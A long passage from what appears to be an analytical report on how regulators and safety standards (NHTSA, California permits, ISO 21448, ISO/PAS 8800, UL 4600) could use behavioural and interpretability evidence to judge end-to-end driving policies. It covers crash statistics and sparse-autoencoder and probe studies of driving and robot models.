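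NHTSA does not have to approve the remedy before the manufacturer installs it. If later incidents suggest that the remedy is inadequate, the agency can open an investigation called a recall query. It did this in April 2024 after crashes of Tesla cars that had received an update to the Autopilot driver-assistance system. A manufacturer could also defend itself here with evidence about the driving policy's internals, but it would have trouble persuading the agency while the crashes continued.

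### Exemptions and crash reports

An exemption application is the closest thing in federal practice to an approval file. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for temporary permission to sell vehicles that do not meet a particular standard, for example because they have no steering wheel or pedals. Depending on the legal ground it chooses, the manufacturer may have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA can refuse the application or grant it, with or without conditions.

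In July 2026 the agency allowed Zoox to commercially deploy up to 2,500 purpose-built robotaxis a year for two years. Fischer describes the oversight structure as new and adaptable. The agency was also reviewing an application from Robomart, which makes a driverless delivery vehicle.

A manufacturer could submit evidence about its driving policy's internals in an exemption application, to support a claim that its tests predict how the vehicle will drive. NHTSA could also require further analysis as a condition of the exemption, since the decision covers one applicant and does not need a test that applies to every car. But the legal question is how the missing equipment affects safety. An applicant without mirrors first has to show that its sensors do the mirrors' job, and a camera test would show this more directly than an analysis of the policy.

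This opportunity may also shrink. NHTSA is rewriting standards that assume a human driver, and in June 2026 it proposed removing the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles. Morrison also wants to drop the requirement for mirrors. Once a purpose-built robotaxi meets the revised standards, its manufacturer can certify it like any other car, without applying for an exemption. Unless the planned competence standard is ready by then, NHTSA will lose one of its few chances to examine a driving system before it is in wide use.

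NHTSA receives crash reports more regularly. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or level 2 driver assistance, and in March 2026 it sought to extend this programme with modifications. A report describes the crash and the vehicle, so it is behavioural evidence. Investigators can still use it to decide which crashes justify examining the driving policy's internals, provided the company has kept the camera frames and the exact software version.

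### California's permits

States control licensing, registration and traffic law, and California uses these powers to require permits for automated vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Applicants describe where and under what conditions their vehicles will drive, and provide information about testing and safety.

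A company could add an analysis of its driving policy to an application, but the permits depend mainly on testing, operating plans and conduct on the road. The department can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023, within weeks of the pedestrian accident. It cited the risk to the public and Cruise's misleading account of what the car had done, neither of which required an explanation of the software.

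Federal rules could narrow California's choices. Once NHTSA adopts a standard for some aspect of vehicle performance, the Safety Act generally prevents a state from enforcing a different standard for the same aspect. A federal test of how an ADS responds to school buses could therefore stop California from setting its own performance test for the same behaviour, including one based on a policy's internals. The state would keep its authority over traffic offences and could still penalise a robotaxi's failure to stop for a school bus.

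## What ISO 21448 and related standards rely on

Regulations leave manufacturers considerable freedom in how they show that a driving policy is safe, and manufacturers take many of their methods from voluntary standards. The most relevant is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers dangerous behaviour by vehicles in which nothing has broken. Engineers can follow it using only tests and analysis of driving scenarios, but evidence about the policy's internals could help them search for conditions that make a car behave dangerously, including rare ones that ordinary testing can miss.

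### Dangerous behaviour without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken sensor wire or a memory error that changes one of a network's weights. It rests on the assumption that a vehicle is safe as long as it does what its designers intended, and its requirements are meant to prevent or control departures from that behavior.

A learned driving policy can be dangerous without any fault in the hardware or software. Suppose a policy has learned to copy the car ahead and follows it through a red light. Every chip worked, and the software correctly computed the policy's output from its weights. ISO (2022) assigns such cases to ISO 21448, along with cases where a car misperceives its surroundings or handles unusual conditions badly. It notes that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

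In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as no specified response to an uncommon road sign, or a technical limitation, such as a camera with too short a range. It does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

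In the red-light example, the functional insufficiency is the policy's reliance on the car ahead, and the triggering condition is that car running the light. Someone gets hurt only if there is cross traffic and nobody avoids the collision. The policy could therefore make the same mistake many times without causing a crash, and the mistake would not appear in crash records.

ISO 21448 has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning and actuation (the steering and braking hardware), followed by one for the integrated system. This structure suits a modular system better than an end-to-end model, which has no interface where sensing can be tested separately. A linear probe could only partly replace the sensing test, because the policy may not use the information the probe detects.

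### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario in ISO 21448 is a sequence of traffic scenes, including what the road users do. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a policy at red lights, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops behind a stationary car, as tests have confirmed. | The car follows another through the light, as tests have shown. |
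| **Unknown** | The car would stop at a light of unusual design, but nobody has checked. | The car would ignore the light if a certain poster stood beside it, and nobody has noticed. |

The work begins with a specification of what the vehicle should do. Engineers then identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. When they find a hazardous scenario, they can change the system, restrict where it operates, or have it hand over to a driver. They then retest the known scenarios.

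Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because nobody can list them. Engineers look for them with long drives and simulations, and estimate the risk from those they have not found.

### Deciding how much testing is enough

An acceptance criterion defines what level of risk is reasonable. It can be a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre, which engineers derive from traffic statistics. It can also be a comparison. For example, when a lane-keeping system steers when it should not, ISO suggests comparing the disturbance with one caused by a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to manage.

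A validation target is the test result that engineers will use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion is at most one violation per 100,000 red lights. By the rule used earlier for school buses, engineers need about three times as many approaches without a failure, so the target could be 300,000 approaches with no violation. This gives 95 per cent confidence, but only for the mix of situations in the test. In a town where nobody runs red lights, 300,000 approaches would not test whether the policy follows another car through one.

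Before release, the engineers evaluate all the evidence and recommend whether to put the system on the road. The 2022 edition also added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release, so that hazards found in use are corrected. In Austin, this kind of monitoring came from outside Waymo, when school bus cameras recorded a hazardous scenario that had been unknown.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

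Manufacturers don't have to follow ISO 21448 merely because ISO published it, but the standard gains force when the people who judge vehicles measure them against it. UN Regulation No. 157 requires assessors of automated lane-keeping systems to be competent in ISO 26262 and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. An assessor with that training will expect a safety case to address triggering conditions, and a manufacturer that uses another method has to explain why it is as good. The standard's vocabulary spreads in the same way, as when NHTSA described the problem in its July 2026 letter about emergency scenes as a functional insufficiency.

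ISO describes the standard as a "general argument framework and guidance", which leaves room for new methods. A manufacturer could present an analysis of its network as part of the search for triggering conditions. An assessor who had never seen a sparse autoencoder would at least know what the analysis was for and that a test should follow.

### How many miles without a death

Rare and serious events require an enormous amount of testing. By the rule used above for red lights, a fleet must drive about 3/p miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its true death rate per mile is below p.

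US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this rate in 2016 to calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. The ITF's figure of one death per 74 million miles lowers this to 222 million. A single death during the trial would raise the 275 million to about 435 million, even if that death was bad luck.

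A manufacturer can hardly drive this far before approval. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 55 years. Simulation can add miles much faster, but those miles are useful only to the extent that the simulator produces the rare situations in which people die.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same for every mile, but developers change it often. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and Waymo's safety data page lists 271.3 million through June. That is about 51 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the fleet would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one version. With monthly updates, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the company could show only that the version's death rate was below about 17.5 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human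 rate.

Ignoring all the miles driven before an update would be too strict. If an authority counted each old mile as half a mile, a record of 271 million miles without a death would still show, on the day of the update, that the death rate was below about twice the human rate. But an authority cannot tell from the mileage alone how much the old miles should count. The developer of a modular system can argue that an update to route planning left pedestrian detection unchanged. Retraining an end-to-end model may change weights throughout the network, so its developer would need other evidence that the new version still detects pedestrians as well as the old one did.

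### What robotaxi data establish

Behavioural evidence works much better for injuries than for deaths because injuries are far more common. Waymo compares its vehicles with human drivers in the same cities and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last column of this table applies the 3/p rule to Waymo's human benchmarks.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Miles without such a crash needed to show a lower rate |
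|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 14 million |

Waymo's fleet drives 14 million miles in less than a month. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes at the benchmark rate, and Waymo's vehicles would have about 11 at their average rate. This difference is far too large to be chance, so a company of this size can check whether each monthly version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though not whether it has fewer deaths.

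The human benchmark involves some judgement. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, and excludes freeways.

An outside study by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance publication, the study covered about 50 million driverless miles, and the results varied widely by city. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' rate in Phoenix but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was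 small. Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, based on 21 million miles there, but IIHS measured a different type of crash. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

These results establish that Waymo's vehicles have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same kinds of road. This is strong evidence, and no finding about a network's internals could replace it. It also limits how harmful any hidden mechanism can be. Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the benchmark predicts, so they cannot often be driving through red lights into cross traffic.

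The evidence applies only to Waymo's system in the places where it has driven. Quartz (2026) notes that, according to analysts, Waymo drives only on urban roads mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo's record is not evidence about another developer's new policy, even if that policy drives in the same city.

A fleet with good averages can still have a specific fault. Waymo had to recall the fleet with these low injury rates because its cars could pass stopped school buses. Such passes are unacceptable, but they rarely end in a crash, so they hardly affect crash rates. Waymo itself describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to judge whether its system is ready for the road.

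### Could internal evidence find what sampling misses?

The second premise of the case for acceptance is that internal evidence adds to behavioural evidence, and the search for triggering conditions is a good place to test it. ISO 21448 uses the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition that engineers suspect but have not confirmed, so a finding about a network's internals can be useful before anyone has proved it.

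Suppose a policy runs a red light whenever the car ahead does, and the car ahead does so at one red light in 20,000. A test fleet that records 10,000 red lights has a 61 per cent chance of never meeting this situation. The policy would have a perfect record, although its true failure rate is five times the limit of one in 100,000. Testing at 300,000 red lights would almost certainly reveal the fault, since the situation should arise about 15 times, but this might happen late in development. An engineer who had found that a "car ahead" feature influences the policy's traffic-light score could test the situation on the first day.

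Motzkus and Bernhard found such a feature but did not show that it causes red-light violations. The model's average score for obeying traffic lights was 0.9987 out of 1, but scenes without a traffic light presumably receive full marks, which would raise the average. If only one scene in 20 had a red light, the model could have failed at 2.6 per cent of them. The obvious way to find out is to count violations at red lights, which requires no access to the network.

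*DriveZero* (2026) reports that a policy's red-light violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent after researchers added a red-light objective to its training. But all six of its scores on nuPlan, a public driving benchmark, also fell, because nuPlan does not count red-light violations. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have preferred the policy that ran more red lights. Counting the violations directly, a better behavioural measure, was enough to correct this.

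A sceptic can therefore reply that a good test designer would find the triggering conditions without internal evidence. For the red-light example, this is right. ISO 21448 already requires engineers to look for triggering conditions related to planning algorithms, sensors and foreseeable misuse. Anyone who knows that driving policies learn from recorded traffic should suspect that they copy other cars. The designer can then test all six combinations of a red or green light with no car, a stationary car or a moving car ahead. Internal evidence might still remind a careless team to run these tests.

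Designers can also test a long list of factors without trying every combination. Twenty factors with two values each produce 1,048,576 combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can include every combination of values for any two factors. ISO lists a guide to this method, called combinatorial testing, in its bibliography. The eight tests find faults that depend on one or two factors, provided that the policy fails reliably whenever the values that trigger the fault are present.

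The reply is weaker for factors that nobody has listed. Motzkus and Bernhard found that several features respond to a car ahead and differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Few test designers would vary the colour of the car ahead at a red light. The finding gives engineers a reason to check whether colour affects whether the model stops, though it does not show that it does. They could check by repainting a simulated car, which takes almost no effort.

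ISO's bibliography also includes a paper on "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. A network can similarly get the right answers by using a cue that its developers never considered. Running more tests that contain the same cue will not expose this reliance. Methods that examine the network can suggest cues that nobody thought to test for.

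Simulation software offers a serious alternative, however. It can change scenes automatically, keep the changes that make the policy drive worse, and repeat until the policy fails. This method can also find factors nobody thought of, and each result is an actual failure in simulation rather than a suspicion. To test whether internal evidence adds something, researchers could plant the same faults in copies of a policy and give two teams the same budget to find them, but let only one team examine the activations. If that team found more of the faults, or found them sooner, this would be good evidence for the premise.

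A condition too rare for testing to find can still matter. If the policy fails at one red light in a million, it meets the limit of one in 100,000, and that is sometimes a good reason to accept the risk. But failures that could kill many people need a much stricter limit, and a condition that is rare in one city may be common in the next. For example, a policy that copies other cars might do well where drivers obey traffic lights and badly where they often don't. Test results from the first city could not show this, but an engineer who knew about the copying could predict it before the company expanded.

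The premise therefore holds in a limited form. Internal evidence can suggest triggering conditions that sampling would probably miss and that a test designer might not think of. It is most useful when a policy relies on unexpected cues or is moved to a new place. Engineers still have to confirm each suspicion by testing, and the test result is then the stronger evidence for the safety case.

### What related standards require about the model itself

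ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is of little help with a model's internals. The standard covers only malfunctioning behaviour, according to UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. It can help ensure that the vehicle's computer runs the network correctly, but a network that runs correctly may still have learned the wrong thing. A new edition is in preparation, and ISO registered the project for its part on safety analyses in October 2024.

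ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals directly with AI in road vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. It does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it does not explain how to analyse a driving policy's activations.

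Two requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 could still lead engineers to look inside. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists both. Developers must carry out a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable, of its architectural elements". They must also provide evidence for confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality and properties". A policy that obeys traffic lights by copying other cars has an unintended property, and a test with the usual traffic would not reveal it. None of the design and verification requirements that Hawkins lists calls for an explanation of the network's decisions.

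Hawkins applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs, and the resulting safety argument relies almost entirely on data and performance. The requirements include detecting a stop sign correctly in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and locating the sign to within 1.2 metres. Hawkins converts these into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, which the network must reach in rain, fog and glare and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. The developers train and test candidate networks on about 52,000 images, and people outside the development team create the images for the final verification.

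The example also includes DeepCert, a method that finds how much haze the network can tolerate before it fails the requirement. Part of DeepCert is formal verification, a mathematical check of whether any change within set limits can alter the network's answer. This check uses the network's weights, but its result concerns outputs and doesn't explain how the network recognises a sign. Evidence calculated from weights can therefore fit into a conventional safety argument if it supports a clear performance requirement.

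Hawkins's argument would be hard to transfer to an end-to-end model. The stop-sign detector outputs a labelled box for each sign, so testers can count its mistakes. A policy that outputs only a path produces no boxes, so the requirement to detect signs in 95 per cent of frames can't be applied to it. Its developer could test whether the car stops, or train a probe to detect stop signs in the activations, but the probe's errors might not match the policy's.

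ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the safety of a complete automated vehicle at levels 3 and 4. It combines safety by design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment. Because its safety objectives concern the whole automated driving system in a vehicle, a finding about one network would matter only as support for a claim about how the vehicle drives. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when ISO published it in April 2025.

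UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, is built around the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the March 2023 edition extended the standard to driverless lorries. UL 4600 gives developers prompts, or topics to consider when building the safety case. These topics include biased training data and inaccurate simulation models, according to the standard's scope as reproduced by GlobalSpec.

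UL 4600 most clearly leaves room for unfavourable internal evidence. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams should add relevant items to the lists of prompts. A team that discovers a shortcut in its policy could hardly omit it just because no prompt mentions shortcuts. The team could also use a favourable finding to support a claim under the standard, but it would have to explain why the method deserves confidence.

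Engineers usually combine these standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a paper published by SAE, describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for vehicles at levels 3 to 5 and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083. ISO 21448 applies to all these levels but covers only some sources of risk. A complete safety case must also cover faults, cybersecurity and how the company operates its vehicles.

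ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, remains current, but a second edition entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026 and is still several drafts and votes from being final. The committee could use this revision to explain how engineers should verify sensing and planning when a single network does both.

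## What researchers have found inside driving policies

In 2026 two groups trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on end-to-end driving policies, and each believed it was the first to do so. Motzkus and Bernhard published in July, and Gagvani and colleagues in October. Both groups found features that match things a driver would recognise, such as a car ahead or a left turn, and both changed planned paths by altering features. They have much weaker evidence about why a particular feature affects the driving.

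Most of these tests were open-loop, meaning the policy planned a path from recorded frames but could not affect the frames that followed. If it planned to drift left, the next frame still showed the view from wherever the human driver had steered. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in simulation, the car follows the policy's plan, so a small error can grow into a crash.

### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

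Motzkus works for AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier. With Bernhard, he placed an SAE directly before the scoring heads of GTRS, the path-scoring model described earlier. They grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes, and one group responded to vehicles ahead. They then measured how strongly each feature i influences each scoring head h:

I(h, i) = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i set to its average)|

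Here f_h(z) is the score that head h outputs when the features have strengths z. The car-ahead features influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model learned this from its training data, in which a close car ahead often means a junction or a light.

The measurement shows only that the traffic-light head uses information about the car ahead. The formula takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a car ahead raises or lowers the traffic-light score. The researchers calculated the measurement from only ten frames per feature, those in which the feature was most active. A change in one head's score also need not change which path the policy selects.

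A second measurement was more reassuring. When the researchers repeated the analysis for paths that would probably hit the car ahead, the same features influenced the heads that predict collisions much more strongly, as they should in a sensible policy.

### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve the driving. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and retested the model on NAVSIM, a public benchmark of recorded scenes.

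NAVSIM gives each planned path a score between 0 and 1, in roughly this form:

score = (product of the rule checks) × (weighted average of the quality measures)

The rule checks cover whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. Failing a check sets the score for that scene to zero or, in some cases, halves it. The quality measures include progress along the route and whether the car keeps enough time to a possible collision. The benchmark then averages the scores over all scenes.

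| Measure | With the SAE | With three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The altered model also scored higher than the original model without an SAE, which scored 0.524. The car made less progress after the change, but this lowered the score only a little because driving slowly reduces just one of several averaged measures, whereas leaving the road once reduces a scene's whole score to zero. The product of the average results of the four rule checks rose from about 0.61 to 0.82, which more than made up for the lost progress.

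A policy that preferred slower, more cautious paths might have gained as much. The researchers describe the altered model as more conservative. Giving progress less weight when GTRS chooses among its candidate paths, without changing any feature, would test this. Extra caution does not help everywhere. Jain and colleagues found that shortening a different planner's paths to the free distance ahead helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing, and did harm in others.

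A more serious problem with the comparison is that the size of the SAE alone changed the driving score a great deal. Motzkus and Bernhard trained SAEs of several sizes. Among those of the same basic type, one with 128 features lowered the score to 0.418 and one with 1,024 features raised it to 0.552, with no features switched off in either. This difference of 0.134 is larger than the 0.096 gained by switching off the three features. The 128-feature SAE lowered the model's score by a fifth even though it reproduced 98 per cent of the variance in the activations.

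GTRS is evidently very sensitive to small disturbances just before its scoring heads. To show that these three features were special, the researchers needed to switch off many random sets of three and compare the results, but they report no such test. An authority that received this experiment in a safety case should ask for that comparison.

### A rear camera that changed nothing

The same researchers studied a second model, iPAD, which takes in several camera views. When they removed the rear camera, the SAE's feature activations did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the model's prediction back to that camera, so small changes to the rear image would not have measurably changed the prediction.

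The model had apparently performed well enough on its training data without using the view behind the car. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM data may also ignore that view. This could be dangerous on a motorway, because the car could not tell whether a faster vehicle was approaching from behind in the lane it was about to enter.

This would be their most useful finding for an approval authority. A manufacturer's system description lists the sensors, and a reader would assume that the policy uses them. An assessor can easily confirm the finding without an SAE by blanking the rear camera, running the policy on the same scenes and comparing the planned paths. If the paths are identical even when a fast car is approaching from behind, the description is misleading, regardless of how the SAE's features are labelled.

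### A planner that already knew its route

Gagvani and colleagues built a small planner that takes input from a single front camera, the car's own motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one it predicts will be closest to what a human driver would do. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 384 features on the planner's activations, allowing 24 to be active at once.

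Many of the features fell into four groups, and features in the same group tended to be active together. One group matched left turns, one right turns, one driving straight at low speed, and one driving straight at high speed. The researchers could identify the route instruction in 98.3 per cent of scenes by checking which group was most active, although they had not used the instruction to form the groups.

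The planner had received the instruction as an input, so the result shows that it kept this information and that the SAE could separate it out. That is a reasonable check on the method, but it is little evidence of how the planner processes what is on the road. The overall accuracy also makes the method look better than it is, because most driving is straight. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns. These figures imply that between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right about that often.

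A better experiment measured how much the features depend on the camera. The researchers ran the planner on 9,000 images, six times each, once for every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5 per cent. The remaining 67 per cent came from the instruction and the car's motion. The features therefore depend partly on the image, but they vary mostly with information that doesn't require a camera. These figures don't measure how much the chosen path depends on the image, since some features affect the path more than others.

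### Turning green lights red

Gagvani and colleagues tested whether features respond to particular objects by altering images with editing software. They turned 193 green lights red and added 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians, without changing the route instruction or the car's motion. In one example, turning a light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

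The researchers also published examples of failures. In one, the software put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted some parked cars, so nobody could tell which change had affected the features. In another, it added a pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path. In a third, it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. An assessor would be most interested in the third, since the fault may lie with the planner.

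The change in the path is behavioural evidence, and anyone who can run the policy can collect it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) did this for six published policies, using edited images of 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. Where the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9 per cent of the policies' responses were genuine avoidance. For every policy, the median change in planned distance was at most 8 centimetres. These tests were open-loop, so a policy might still have reacted a moment later, but the result is alarming. The researchers obtained it without examining any activations. According to the paper, most of its verdicts needed only a few dozen frames.

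Internal evidence has to add information, for example by identifying the features through which a red light makes the car stop. Gagvani and colleagues looked for these features by comparing two measurements. They recorded how much each feature changed when an edit introduced a reason to stop, and how much the planned braking changed when they raised that feature by hand. If a feature signals that the car should stop, it should rise when the light turns red, and raising it should make the car brake harder.

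A feature's response to the image and its effect on braking agreed in direction in 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement moderate, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.172). A feature's response accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how features affected braking. If an engineer used the responses of 100 features to a red light to predict how each would affect braking, about 39 predictions would have the wrong direction, and even the correct ones would give almost no indication of the size of the effect.

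Some individual features were much more dependable. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. But this feature belongs to the group that is most active in fast, straight driving, so researchers could not have predicted from its group that it controls the brakes. A manufacturer could perhaps make a sound claim about one feature it had tested thoroughly, but it could not infer what a feature does from the pictures that activate it.

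A small added network that read the SAE's features also reduced the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres. The same network reduced it by 2.74 per cent when it read the original activations instead, so most of the useful information was available without an SAE.

### Predictions that come too late

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* examined policies that receive the positions of other vehicles as input instead of camera images. The researchers trained the policies on recordings released by Waymo and had them drive in a simulator. They then trained linear probes to predict, from the policies' activations, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later.

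The policies drove well on average. One, trained by trial and error in the simulator, covered 99 per cent of the distance to its goals. But in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared in the activations too late to be much use. With more training data, the policies learned to ignore distant vehicles but did not fully learn which nearby ones were dangerous.

In a test that required no access to the network, the researchers also removed other vehicles from the simulation at random. The policies drove worse, even though an emptier road should be easier to drive on. They had apparently come to rely on other traffic.

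In a final experiment, the researchers corrected the policies' mistaken predictions by changing the activations, and the planned path became safer. This is good evidence that the policies use their predictions when they plan. But the researchers used a second probe to read the planned path from the activations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the car would have avoided the crash. They also excluded all scenes with traffic lights because their simulator could not handle them.

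Even so, late predictions are a useful warning. Engineers can test how the policy handles vehicles that cut in suddenly, and check after retraining whether the predictions come earlier. If the number of near-collisions falls but the predictions still come late, the improvement may not extend to new situations.

### What robot arms add

Researchers who study robot arms can change a feature inside a policy, then run the robot and see whether it still completes its task. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions. In 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* used activations to control one of these models on a physical robot without retraining the model.

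Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on two robot policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They could interpret 95 of the 120 randomly chosen features they examined. One feature was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When the researchers held this feature high, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried something. Raising it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed a basket out of the way.

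The features in these examples affect behaviour in the way their names suggest, but the examples come from only three tasks each. Swann and colleagues warn that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect when they used them to steer the model's behaviour. This is consistent with the weak correlation in Gagvani and colleagues' planner.

Moreover, most of the features did not represent general skills. The researchers classified about 97 per cent of the features in π0.5 as tied to particular training episodes or scenes when the training set was small and repetitive, and 89 per cent when it was more varied. The classification is rough because it rests on 30 features that the researchers labelled by hand.

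A driving policy could similarly recognise a junction from its training data and recall the path that the human driver took there. It would then do well in any test at that junction. For a related reason, Motzkus and Bernhard chose a medium-sized SAE, partly to avoid features that only identify individual recordings. If a manufacturer found many such features, an authority would have good reason to test the policy on roads that are not in the training data.

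Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful controls in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They divided each task into events, such as approaching, grasping and releasing an object, and looked for features whose activation changed at those moments. They then switched off one feature at a time and counted how often the simulated robot still completed its task.

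OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts. It succeeded in 49 per cent on average with one of the event-related features switched off, and in 69 per cent with a random feature switched off. The comparison with a random feature, which the experiment with the three GTRS features lacked, makes this result far more convincing. The event-related features were not specific to particular tasks, however. Switching them off did about as much damage in other tasks, so they probably serve skills that many tasks share.

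The same method gave different results in π0.5. In the part of the model that processes images and language, switching off a single feature had little effect. In the part that produces movements, switching off almost any highly active feature reduced the success rate to nearly zero, and switching off even random features lowered it by up to 23 percentage points. An authority that had seen the method work on one policy could not assume it would work on another, or even in a different layer of the same policy.

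Jin and colleagues also found that an SAE can reproduce activations almost perfectly and still make the robot fail its tasks. When they replaced OpenVLA's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and changed nothing else, the success rate fell to 35 per cent at the last layer and almost to zero at three earlier ones. At two of those three, the SAE captured more than 99 per cent of the variance. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a slight error can lead it to choose the wrong step, and the errors accumulate as the robot moves.

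To avoid this, they changed only the part of the activation vector h that belongs to the feature under test:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

Here D(z) is the SAE's reconstruction, and z′ is z with one feature changed. Whatever the SAE fails to capture stays in h. Driving-policy researchers could use the same formula. It would remove the main doubt about the GTRS experiment, in which inserting the SAE changed the driving before anyone switched off a feature.

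*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant, Zhao and Wang, compared three policies using more than 25,000 robot runs and found that the models rely mainly on vision when combining their inputs. Experiments on this scale need not be too expensive for developers of driving policies, who already run large numbers of simulated drives and could repeat some of them with features switched off.

### Monitors that read activations

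A runtime monitor checks a policy while it drives and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely, so that the car can slow down or hand over to a simpler system. Some monitors use the policy's activations. An authority could judge such a monitor by counting the failures it catches and its false alarms, without knowing what the activations represent. That makes the monitor easier to accept than a claim about how the policy works internally, provided that using the activations improves the monitor's performance.

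In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested how well monitors distinguish failures from successes in VAD, an end-to-end planner. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path. They rated each monitor by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give a rating of 0.5.

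One kind of monitor flags unfamiliar scenes by learning which activations were common in training and detecting unusual ones. This was almost useless for VAD, with ratings of 0.50 and 0.53 for a slightly broader definition of failure that included collisions. It worked better for a network that draws maps of lanes, where the best such monitor reached 0.73. Unfamiliar scenes can be easy to drive through, and a planner can make mistakes in scenes that look ordinary.

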